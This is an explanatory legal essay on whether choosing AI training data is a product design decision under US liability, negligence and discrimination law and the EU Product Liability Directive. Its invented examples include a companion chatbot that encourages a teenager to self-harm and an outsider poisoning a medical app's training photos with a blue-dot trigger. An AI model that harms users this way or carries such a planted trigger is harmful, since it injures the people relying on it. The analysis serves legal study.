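# Is Choosing Training Data a Design Decision in Liability and Discrimination Law?

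## How training data is chosen and which laws apply

Training data is what an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from: text, images, records, labels, and the scores people give to a model's answers. Curation is engineers' term for collecting these examples, discarding many of them, labeling some, and deciding how much each kind should count. A firm that trains or substantially changes a model is its developer, and a firm that uses the model, such as an employer with a screening tool, is its deployer.

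When a model injures someone or rejects applicants from one group more often than another, its training data may be the cause. In the United States, the person harmed would most likely bring a claim under product liability, negligence or discrimination law. Judges and legislators developed these laws with things like brakes and hiring tests in mind, long before anyone trained a model on the web. Whether a developer is liable for its choice of data depends on how well that choice fits the older legal categories.

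### How a model learns from examples

In ordinary programming a person writes the rules, but in machine learning a person supplies examples and a goal, and a computer searches for rules that meet the goal. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) compares this to giving a driver a destination instead of a route.

A model is, for the most part, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training a program takes an example, compares the model's output with the right answer, measures the error and nudges the parameters so that the error shrinks. It does this over and over, across the whole dataset. In symbols, it looks for the parameters θ that solve

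$$\min_\theta \sum_i w_i \,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ the right answer for it, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's own answer, $\ell$ a measure of the error and $w_i$ the weight of that example. The computer finds θ. People settle nearly everything else, including which examples are in the sum at all. A language model in its first and longest stage, pretraining, needs no human labels, because the right answer is simply the next fragment of the text.

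### Where people choose

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide the making of generative AI into eight stages and find choices with legal consequences at every one. Outsiders can rarely see those choices in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data and code behind its Olmo 3 language models.

Developers start by choosing sources and deciding what to exclude. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered out spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long, or full of symbols or repetition, and pages that a language detector did not recognise as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, and deleting duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion.

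The team then decided how much weight to give each topic and source. Web pages supplied 76.1% of the text in the final pretraining mix, academic PDFs 13.6%, and Wikipedia together with Wikibooks 0.04%. To find good proportions, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and used a statistical procedure to predict which mixture would do best on a set of tests. For web text, the procedure favoured science and software. In a trial on a larger model, the new mixture raised average performance but made 13 of 54 tasks slightly worse. When the team used tests that stressed mathematics or coding instead, the procedure returned a different mixture, so the proportions depended on what people had decided to count as a good result.

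Other developers do much less. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small, openly documented model, describes weighting each source by its size on disk.

A developer can also create examples. *K2-V2* (2025) describes roughly 950 billion words of question-and-answer pairs that a small language model wrote from existing documents. Ettinger and colleagues selected academic forums on Reddit and had an OpenAI model rewrite the posts as multiple-choice questions. *DataOrchestra* (2026), a paper on automated curation, acknowledges that such synthetic data can carry invented facts into the model trained on it.

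Before anyone labels the examples for a model that sorts or predicts, somebody must decide what the label measures. That decision can matter more than any filter. Hilbert describes a health-risk algorithm, typical of tools that affect about 200 million people a year in the United States. Its designers wanted to find patients who needed extra care, and they had the model predict past healthcare costs. Where Black patients had received less care than equally sick white patients, their costs were lower. The algorithm therefore scored them as healthier than they were, an error that accurate cost records would not prevent.

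Later stages of training use smaller datasets, and the choices are more targeted. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, selected dataset. Lee and colleagues note that a different firm may carry it out. Developers also ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers like those rated highly. Choosing this data includes choosing the raters and their instructions.

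### Single items and automatic filters

For data on the scale of 252.6 billion web pages, people write a rule and a program applies it. Nobody makes a decision about each page, as a rater does about an answer when preferring it to another. A person who glanced at one page each second would need about 8,000 years to see them all.

The rule may still rest on careful human judgment. To keep private papers out of their PDF collection, Ettinger and colleagues had annotators identify which types of document were not meant for the public. The resulting scheme excluded bank statements but allowed conference papers, although both might give a person's name and employer. Language models then applied the scheme to roughly 156 million files and removed 4.9% of them. To filter web pages for quality, the team gave a program examples of good text (sets of instructions, forum explanations and chatbot conversations)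 and ordinary web text for contrast. A page then scored well if it resembled the good examples, whatever it claimed.

Two practices complicate the legal question. In *DataOrchestra*, a trained program picks a treatment for each document separately, so no human makes the choice for any particular document. Some developers also do little filtering of their own. *OPEN-1B* relies on filters that other groups had already run and does not remove any more duplicates, so some near-copies remain. This is still a decision, though mostly a decision to trust the choices those groups made.

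Hilbert argues that, despite this, a model's output is still linked to human intention. The maker of a die chooses how many sides it has and how they balance, though not the next roll, and Hilbert would grade responsibility by how specific the maker's intention was. The comparison is persuasive about who made the choice but weaker about what they knew, because a die's maker can list every possible outcome, while no developer can list what a model will learn from billions of pages.

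### Two invented examples

Suppose a software firm (the developer) builds a résumé screener for an employer (the deployer). The employer provides ten years of applications, each labeled "hired" or "not hired", and the firm trains a model to predict that label for new applicants. During that period, the employer's managers hired mostly men for technical jobs. The firm deletes the field for sex before training, but the screener still gives lower scores to many qualified women because it uses details that are associated with being a woman, such as a women's college or a gap in employment.

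Now suppose another firm offers a companion chatbot, a program that chats with users as a friend or partner would. The firm trains the model on fiction and web forums, filtering out spam and pornography but not threads in which people encourage each other to self-harm. It then fine-tunes the model on conversations that raters found warm and absorbing. A distressed teenager confides in the chatbot over several months, the chatbot begins to encourage self-harm, and the teenager is badly injured. No employee wrote or approved those replies. They are emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that results from training but that the developer did not specify.

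### What a plaintiff must show

A product liability plaintiff must show that the defendant made or sold a product, that the product was defective when it left the defendant's hands, and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. A common test for design defects requires proof of a reasonable alternative design, which *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes as one that was safer than the product on sale, affordable and practical. Lawyers often call product liability "strict", meaning that fault is irrelevant, but the label is misleading for design claims, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) shows have moved toward negligence. Plaintiffs suing over software may also struggle to show that it is a product, since courts have often treated it as a service. According to Law360's *OpenAI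 Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI makes a related argument in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting, denying that ChatGPT is a product.

Negligence concerns conduct, so the plaintiff need not show that the AI system is a product. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused actual harm of a foreseeable kind. Professionals must meet the standard of a prudent expert in their field. *Operational Agency* (2026) would extend that standard to a "reasonable AI developer" and would treat the choice of training constraints as evidence of whether the developer took care. But Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, points out that people injured by a wholly unforeseeable malfunction generally receive no compensation, and that plaintiffs will struggle to prove causation when a model's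 workings are opaque even to its makers.

Discrimination law applies within particular relationships, such as employment, lending and housing. The main federal statute for hiring is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which allows a rejected applicant to bring two kinds of claim. For disparate treatment, the applicant must prove that the employer acted because of a protected trait such as race or sex. For disparate impact, the applicant doesn't have to prove this but must show, usually with statistics, that a particular practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

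Product liability mainly compensates injury to people and property, so the applicant in the invented examples, who has lost only the chance of a job, will get little from it. The teenager was injured but has no obvious claim under discrimination law, since the chatbot firm is not an employer, a lender or a landlord, and it did not treat the teenager worse because of a protected trait.

### What an early ruling decides

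Many American rulings on AI harm come at the first stage of a lawsuit, when the defendant files a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law would provide no remedy even if everything in the complaint were true. The judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they add up to a plausible claim, without hearing evidence on whether the product was defective or the defendant careless. A plaintiff who survives the motion may then demand internal documents, which is important when the developer has kept its dataset secret, but still has to prove the case.

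Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app. The order of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) repeats her allegation that user-made characters rely primarily on the company's programming and training data, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge also ruled, for that stage of the case, that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. The ruling did not decide whether the app had any defect, and the suit ended before anyone proved one. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties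 agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the suit.

In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the judge decided a motion to dismiss, and ruled only that a job applicant had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used its hiring software. Commentators sometimes mistake this kind of ruling for a finding of liability. Hilbert, for example, writes that in *Mobley* a company that used AI for employment screening "was held liable". In *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, by Hilbert's account, a jury did award damages against Meta and Google, but over the design of social media apps, not training data.

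### The exact question

Few would dispute that people choose training data. *K2-V2* explains that removing duplicates makes repetition "a design choice, not an accident", meaning that the team controlled how often a document appeared in training. In law, "design decision" is a term of product liability, and a claim based on one requires more than control over the data. A court would have to accept that the makeup of the dataset is part of a product's design, and the plaintiff would usually have to show that the developer could have chosen a safer dataset at acceptable cost.

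Negligence depends on whether the developer was careless in collecting, filtering or checking the data. Discrimination liability depends on whether using the data, or the model trained on it, amounts to a practice with an unjustified disparate impact, or whether someone chose to use either because of a protected trait. The outcomes can differ for the same dataset. If the software firm tested its résumé screener as thoroughly as any reasonable developer would, a negligence claim against it should fail, but the employer could still lose a disparate impact case over the scores.

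## What kind of product defect a bad dataset is

A person who sues over a dangerous product usually has to name the kind of defect it had, and American courts require different proof for each kind. Calling curation a design decision may help hold developers to account, but it can also protect them, because plaintiffs generally have more to prove when they claim a design defect.

### The three kinds of defect

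The usual categories come from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1998. A Restatement summarises the law and does not bind courts, though they often follow it. Section 2, which readers can find in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an online casebook, lists three kinds of defect:

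- A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.
- A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and the lack of that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.
- A product has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced or avoided those risks, and the lack of them makes the product not reasonably safe.

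*Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) illustrates a manufacturing defect with a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. In a design defect case, the bottle matches its blueprint, and the plaintiff objects to the blueprint itself.

The difference decided *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma*, a 2007 Texas case. Ledesma crashed a nearly new pickup truck. He said the rear axle had come loose and caused the crash, while Ford argued that the crash had knocked it loose. A jury found for Ledesma, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. The court reasoned that without that question, the jurors might have blamed the truck's design, and a design claim in Texas requires proof that a safer design existed.

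States use different tests for design defects. Sharkey reports that few courts have adopted the Restatement's demanding rule on alternative designs, though most now use some form of risk-utility test, which weighs the harm that a different design would avoid against its cost and lost usefulness. The older consumer-expectations test treats a product as defective if it is more dangerous than ordinary consumers expect. According to Clune's *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024), about half the states have dropped or restricted that test for design claims.

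A developer sued over its data will tend to prefer that the court treat the flaw as a design defect. If the court treats it as a manufacturing defect, the plaintiff does not have to propose a better dataset, and the developer cannot defend itself by proving that it was careful.

### Why a dataset looks like part of the design

In *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an article on Australian law that draws on American and European experience, Nguyen (2026) classes training data as a design element, along with a model's architecture and decision-making rules. On this view, an inadequate dataset is a design flaw. The argument is that people choose the data before the product goes on sale, that their choice affects every copy, and that it shapes how the product behaves. These premises are all broadly true, but they support the conclusion less firmly than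 they seem to.

People choose the training data even when filters do most of the sorting, because someone can make a design choice without inspecting every piece. A carmaker that specifies a grade of steel makes a design choice without examining each sheet, and a developer that sets a rule for admitting web pages makes the same kind of choice.

But if the rule is what people chose, a harmful page is part of the design when the rule was meant to let it in, and perhaps not when the rule failed. If some bank statements got past the Olmo 3 team's filter, one lawyer could call them a departure from the plan. Another could answer that the engineers knew no filter working on millions of files is perfect, so a few mistakes were part of the plan. Bolt makers deal with this by specifying a tolerance along with a length, so a bolt slightly too long may still be what the designer ordered. A developer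 that has measured its filter's error rate and accepted it has set something like a tolerance. If the developer never checked, it is much harder to say what the intended design was.

Copies of a model do normally share the same flaws, because a firm trains the model once and then duplicates the file. Nguyen's example of a true manufacturing defect in AI is an interrupted download that leaves one customer with a badly installed system, and the article treats such defects as rare. But a flaw that every copy shares can still be a manufacturing defect, because Section 2 defines one as a departure from the intended design, regardless of how many units depart from it. If a contaminated ingredient falls into a vat, every bottle filled from that vat differs from the recipe. Similarly, an accident in preparing the training data will reach every customer, just as a deliberate choice would.

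Developers can fairly say that they never specified what a model would do in a given conversation, least of all the harmful part, but this is a weak reason to reject the design label. No engineer specifies that a fuel tank will catch fire in a rear-end collision either. A design claim concerns the risks of what the engineer did specify, and the Restatement requires only that those risks be foreseeable. The objection is more useful as a warning about causation. A model's behaviour comes from its data in combination with the training goal, the fine-tuning and whatever the user types, so a plaintiff who shows that the dataset is part of the design has not yet shown that it caused the harm.

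Tschider raises the more basic difficulty that the distinction between design and manufacture assumes a factory, where designers finish a plan and hand it to other people to build. Software developers write, test and revise in cycles until release, so design and manufacture merge. Tschider warns that one court might treat a step as manufacture and apply strict liability, while another treats the same step as design and does not.

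Courts can keep the distinction between design and manufacturing defects for a model that stops learning before its release. They can treat the dataset, code and settings as the design, and the training run as the manufacture that turns them into parameters. On this reading, a model that accurately learned a flawed pattern from data its developer meant to use was built as designed. It has a manufacturing defect only if something happened that the design did not provide for. Courts are free to reject this reading, but it lets them sort most cases without inventing a new category.

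### Four versions of one app

Suppose a firm sells an app that estimates from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous. The app classifies a user's cancerous mole as harmless, and the user delays treatment and dies.

In one version of the story, the firm trained the app mainly on photographs of pale skin, because they were cheap and plentiful, and the user had dark skin. The firm meant to use every photograph, and every label was correct. This dataset is a design defect if any dataset can be. The firm might argue that the app departed from its intended design, because it was meant to work for everybody. But if courts read intentions that generously, nearly every design defect would become a manufacturing defect, because hardly any maker intends its product to hurt people.

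Now suppose the photographs were varied enough, but a contractor's spreadsheet was misaligned by one row, so 2,000 cancerous moles were labeled harmless in the training data. The firm's written instructions required each label to match a doctor's diagnosis. This error fits the category of manufacturing defect well, even though every copy of the app has the same fault. Nguyen counts programming errors as design flaws, and a court that agreed might treat the spreadsheet error the same way. That seems right for code that a firm wrote and meant to ship, but less convincing for data that contradicts the firm's own instructions.

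To prove a manufacturing defect, the plaintiff would still have to find the slipped row. In *Ledesma*, the Texas court required the plaintiff to identify the specific deviation and refused to treat a product's failure as sufficient proof on its own. Ordinary label noise, by contrast, can be part of the design. If doctors disagree about one mole in ten, and the firm knows this and trains on their labels anyway, then it planned to accept some wrong labels, and the plaintiff is back to arguing about design.

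In a third version, an outsider poisons the data by posting photographs where the firm's collecting program will find them. Each shows a cancerous mole beside a small blue dot and is labelled "harmless", so the app learns to clear any mole with a blue dot next to it. The firm neither intended this nor knew of it, so the photographs are much like the contaminated ingredient in the vat. The firm's innocence would not help it, because under the Restatement a manufacturing defect depends on the product's condition at the time of sale, regardless of how much care the firm took. The plaintiff could also argue that collecting medical photographs from open websites without checking them was a bad design. Nguyen classes security vulnerabilities as design flaws, and a plaintiff can plead both kinds of defect.

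The hardest case is an app that keeps learning after sale. It was accurate when the firm released it, but after a year of retraining itself on users' photographs and their reports of what their doctors said, it has become less accurate. Section 2 requires the defect to exist when the product is sold. Tschider argues that design and manufacture never end for systems like this, and that treating the release date as their end would be a legal fiction.

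Part of the problem has a fairly conventional solution. Before the sale, the firm decided that the app would learn, whom it would learn from, and what checks would apply. Every copy reflected those decisions from the first day, so the plaintiff can challenge them as design choices without classifying each later photograph. This approach does not cover deterioration that sensible checks would have missed. For that, the plaintiff may have to rely on duties that continue after sale, such as the duty Sharkey describes to warn people once the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk.

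### When the intended design is a goal

The mole firm's objection that it intended its app to work for everybody is a serious one. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who also works on the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, argued in July 2026 that the present Restatement gives this kind of reasoning real force, with perverse results.

Geistfeld starts from the Restatement's definition of a manufacturing defect as a departure from the design the maker evidently intended. The Restatement treats malfunctions the same way. This approach is easy to apply to an airbag, which the maker intends to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If the airbag follows that specification and a passenger is injured anyway, it has not malfunctioned, and the passenger will have to challenge the design.

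AI developers tend to state their safety measures as outcomes to avoid, such as crashing or showing harmful content. When the intended design is the safe outcome, any harm the measure was supposed to prevent departs from that design. The developer is then strictly liable, no matter how careful it was, even if the failure was unavoidable. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises firms for adopting imperfect safety measures.

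The same reasoning can apply to datasets. Imagine two firms that make companion chatbots. One never tries to remove forum threads that encourage self-harm from its training data. The other tries to remove them all and catches 99 in 100. Each firm's chatbot then injures a teenager because of the threads that remain. The careful firm is easier to sue, because its dataset contains material it meant to exclude and so departs from the intended design. The careless firm's dataset contains just what the firm intended, so the teenager injured by its chatbot has to prove a design defect.

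How serious the problem is depends on what courts accept as the design. If a judge considered only the recipe (the sources, the filter, the number of rounds of training) and ignored the goal, the careful firm's product would match its design. The Texas court's test in *Ledesma* requires a departure from the maker's "specifications or planned output", and a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm is surely not planned output. But the court also wanted the specific deviation identified. Other authorities are more generous to plaintiffs. Tschider quotes a treatise that allows circumstantial proof of a defect where the accident is of a kind that would ordinarily happen only because of one. If a safety filter's failure is a defect by definition, such proof becomes very easy.

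Geistfeld's remedy is to return to section 402A of the previous Restatement, from 1965, which made sellers strictly liable for products in an unreasonably dangerous "defective condition". Drawing on historical work by Michael Green, Geistfeld contends that this rule rested on a kind of warranty that tort law imposes on sellers, a promise that the product will not malfunction in ways that frustrate consumers' expectations. Lawyers generally assume instead that the drafters had manufacturing defects in mind. Unlike a contractual warranty, the tort warranty protects people who did not buy from the maker, and the maker cannot disclaim it. Under this rule, a safety filter would be defective only if it performed more dangerously than consumers expect, and adequately warned consumers do not expect it to stop everything.

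This approach is attractive for datasets because a court would look at how the product performed and would no longer need to know whether a bad example was included deliberately or by accident.

But the consumer-expectations test has well-known weaknesses, and Nguyen thinks AI makes them worse. People may have no expectations about the safety of something so complex, or they may expect too much, like the Tesla drivers who trusted the car's software and stopped paying attention. Courts applying the test also tend to deny compensation for widely known dangers. Nguyen cites research that found self-driving vehicles' accident risk to be 5.25 times higher at dawn or dusk. If that became common knowledge, a court might decide that passengers had accepted the risk. Makers could then reduce their liability by publicising dangers they could have afforded to fix.

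This last objection applies to Geistfeld's proposal, which relies on warnings to keep expectations realistic. A line under the chat window saying that the AI can make mistakes costs nothing. If courts accepted it as adequate, the perfection tax would disappear, and so would much of the incentive to clean the data. Geistfeld is persuasive about the flaw in the current definition, but the remedy will work only if judges insist on warnings specific enough to change what users expect, including users who may be only fourteen.

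### Two bills that put data into the definition

Legislators could end much of this argument by defining "design", and two American bills attempt to do so. The federal one is the *AI LEAD Act* (S.2937), which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. It defines design to include "the selection of any data used for training" a model, as well as training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning. The definition also covers the "usual result" of the intended development process, including "unexpected skills or behaviors". Under this definition, a developer could no longer argue that curating data isn't design, or that a behaviour falls outside the design because nobody specified it. The word "usual" leaves some room for dispute, since a reply that a chatbot gives once in ten million conversations is hardly a usual result.

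Even under this definition, a plaintiff who brings a design claim over a bad dataset must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care over the design and that this failure caused the harm. The plaintiff must also prove that there was a reasonable alternative design, unless the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable".

However, the bill also makes developers strictly liable for products in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, regardless of the care they took. The clause that requires an alternative design refers only to the separate reasonable-care ground. A plaintiff complaining about data would therefore have good reason to plead strict liability and omit the alternative, although a developer could reply that Congress would not have written a special rule for design claims only to let plaintiffs avoid it. Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith, points out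 that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects and puts strict liability into a single category, without explaining what counts as a defect in software. All four versions of the mole app could fall into that category, so the bill would settle whether data selection is design but also make the answer matter less.

The AI LEAD Act would let more people sue because it counts financial and reputational injury as harm. Even a job applicant rejected by a résumé screener might have a product liability claim.

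In mid-June 2026, WTFVote's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Lanphear thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Interest in the subject continues, though, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push by several senators for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models.

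Senator Rachel Ventura introduced SB3502, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), in Illinois on 5 February 2026. The bill's definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", but the selection of training data falls under a separate term, "method of development". The plaintiff must prove that a feasible and practical alternative design existed, and the bill expressly allows a different method of development to count as one. A plaintiff could therefore point to a better dataset, even though datasets are not part of the bill's definition of design.

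Ventura's bill is more favorable to developers than the federal bill. It does not impose strict liability, so the plaintiff must always show a lack of reasonable care. On a design claim, the plaintiff must also prove that the developer knew or should have known of the danger.

SB3502 also appears to contain a serious drafting mistake. It joins its grounds of liability (careless design, careless warnings and a broken warranty) with "and", where the federal bill has "or". Read literally, this would require a plaintiff to prove all three. The bill would then create very few of the "real legal consequences for unsafe AI design" that Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, a group that supports it, described in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Ventura's historic AI protection package heard in committee*. Plaintiffs could still sue under existing Illinois law, which the bill preserves. As of 28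 April 2026, SB3502 was still in committee, with no roll-call votes and a deadline of 15 May, according to PRIA's *AI Product Liability Act*, a page on the bill's progress.

### One test in Europe

The European Union mostly avoids sorting defects into categories. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products, including software and AI. Under its single general test, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design and foreseeable use, but the plaintiff does not have to choose a category of defect or, as a formal requirement, prove an alternative design. For the mole app, the question would be whether people were entitled to expect it to recognise this cancer. The test would be the same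 whether the app failed because of a narrow dataset, a misaligned spreadsheet or a saboteur's blue dots, though the cause could matter as evidence.

Under the directive, a court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and the manufacturer remains responsible after the sale if it keeps control of the product. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian businesses, explains that faulty updates and missing security updates can lead to liability for as long as the manufacturer controls the software. An app that its maker retrains every month would fall under this rule more easily than under section 2 of the Restatement.

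A single test is simpler but vague. The phrase "entitled to expect" goes back to the EU's 1985 directive, on which Australia largely based its law, and Nguyen's criticisms of consumer expectations are aimed at that wording. Australian courts have made the test more definite by turning to technical standards. In one case, a ladder's failure to meet the national standard was strong evidence of a defect. Judges could treat a dataset the same way wherever a standard for datasets exists. Scholars in Europe and Australia still sort defects into the three American categories, so they still use the design label to explain what went wrong.

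The directive covers fewer kinds of loss than the American bills. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, it compensates for injuries to people but not for lost money, so the rejected job applicant would have no claim under it.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By June only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The *PLD Implementation Tracker* records that the German government adopted a draft in December 2025 that follows the directive closely, and that a French parliamentarian asked the justice ministry when a bill would appear and had received no answer. Januschewsky wrote on 4 December that the Austrian government had finished consulting on a draft but had not yet put a bill before parliament.

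The new rules apply to products that go on the market after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. A directive binds governments but doesn't by itself bind private companies. So if a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, someone injured by an AI product there will have to sue under the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

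## Proving that a safer dataset was available

A plaintiff who challenges a dataset as a design defect will eventually have to say what the developer should have used instead. Even where the law does not formally require this, jurors will struggle to judge a risk excessive without some idea of what avoiding it would have taken.

### What the jury compares

Under New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of model instructions for judges to read to juries, jurors decide whether the safety benefits of the plaintiff's proposed change would have exceeded its costs and disadvantages, including any loss of usefulness. In symbols, the change passes if

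$$(n_0 - n_1)\,L > C + U$$

where $n_0$ is the number of injuries the released product causes, $n_1$ the number the alternative would have caused, $L$ the average loss per injury, $C$ the cost of the change and $U$ the value of the usefulness lost.

Suppose the developer who left self-harm threads in the companion chatbot's training data sells the model for one year, and in that year it causes 40 injuries at an average loss of $300,000. The plaintiff proposes a filter that would have removed the threads before training. The filter would have cost $4 million and made the chatbot worth $2 million less to its users, perhaps because it would write duller fiction and change the subject when someone mentions a suicide in the family. To justify these costs, the filter would have had to prevent more than $6 million of harm, which means more than 20 of the 40 injuries.

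If the filter would have reduced injuries to 15, it passes, because it would have prevented 25 injuries, or $7.5 million of harm. If it would have reduced them only to 25, it fails even though it would have prevented 15 injuries, because that is only $4.5 million of harm.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the model stays on sale for two years and the $4 million is a one-off expense, the weaker filter avoids $9 million of harm against $8 million in cost and lost usefulness, so it passes. Lawyers will dispute inputs like these, and juries seldom get such precise ones.

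A plaintiff who shows that another dataset would have been slightly safer can still lose. According to the New Jersey notes, a product can have several reasonably safe designs, so a design isn't defective merely because another is somewhat better. The alternative must also make the product safer overall, so it fails if it would have prevented this plaintiff's injury but hurt more people elsewhere. And it must have been feasible when the product left the maker's control, so a company that released a chatbot in 2023 can object to a filtering method that nobody had worked out until 2025.

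"Cleaner data" is too vague for this test. The plaintiff has to specify which sources or documents should have been removed, what rule would have identified them, and what would have replaced them. The plaintiff then needs evidence that this change would have reduced the injuries, and evidence of its cost and of any abilities the model would have lost. A job applicant proposing a less discriminatory alternative faces a related task. The Restatement's comments do not require a working prototype, and an expert's testimony can be enough, but an expert who has never seen a model trained on the alternative dataset will have a hard time under cross-examination.

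### When the plaintiff can skip the alternative

Some plaintiffs can avoid the calculation or make the developer do it. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the Supreme Court of California allowed plaintiffs to prove a design defect under either the consumer-expectations test or a comparison of risks and benefits. The comparison places an unusual burden of proof on the maker. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, as the legal magazine Verdict (2006) explains. This matters a great deal for a dataset because the developer has the data and the test results.

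The consumer-expectations test applies only where ordinary people know enough about a product to have expectations of it. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a case about how a car behaved in a collision, the Supreme Court of California ruled that the trial judge should not have given the jury that test, because the question was too technical. In doubtful cases, the state's standard instruction, reproduced in Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, has jurors first decide whether consumers can form reasonable minimum safety expectations about the product. New Jersey reserves the test for obvious defects, such as a bicycle whose brakes don't hold.

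A chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm seems as plainly defective as bicycle brakes that don't hold, and a plaintiff could argue that nobody needs a data scientist to see it. But few users of the mole app know how often it should be right about a given type of skin. Relying on consumer expectations alone is also risky. Notice Registry, a site that summarises court cases, describes *Harcourt v. Tesla*, in which a toddler climbed into an open car with the key fob inside and set it moving. The court held that consumers had no settled expectations about the car's novel safety systems, and because the plaintiff had given up the risk-benefit theory, a jury had nothing left to decide.

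### Models trained with and without the data

The best evidence that a safer dataset was available is a pair of models that differ only in their training data. Researchers have trained several such pairs, and the results support plaintiffs' complaints about the information a model contains much more than complaints about its behavior.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a model with little knowledge of the biology behind biological weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the text and some on filtered text. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list. This was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training, and they replaced them with other text to keep the total amount the same. On questions about this biology that did not display the possible answers side by side,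 the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no general loss of ability on standard tests. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training, though it occupied 80 expensive chips for a day and a half.

This study is close to what a court would want, because it specifies a change and reports the measured effect, the cost and a check on lost abilities. But it measured answers to exam questions rather than injuries, so someone would still have to argue from those answers that people were harmed.

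Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar comparison at Anthropic, a commercial developer, on a model they describe only as medium-sized. Filtering out text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons reduced accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter cut the model's accuracy above chance by about a third, with no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities. The team also plotted how safety and usefulness changed as they made the filter stricter or looser, which is roughly the tradeoff that the risk-utility test weighs.

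In one of their experiments, the classifier that best recognised dangerous sample documents did not help when they added it to the filter. The resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than a model trained on unfiltered data. A filter's accuracy on samples is therefore poor evidence of its effect on a model, which should worry expert witnesses.

Defendants will object that these models are far smaller than the ones they sell. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) partly answers this objection. Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that filtering became more effective as the models grew. In a trial that filtered out between 3% and 50% of the text, removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents did less damage to the models'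 grasp of biology, a neighbouring subject, for the same loss of medical ability. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing to match the model filtered by words and phrases on medical text, compared with about one thirtieth to match the model filtered by whole documents. The filtered models were slightly worse at biology and not noticeably worse at other subjects.

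Encouraging self-harm, however, is a behaviour rather than a body of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

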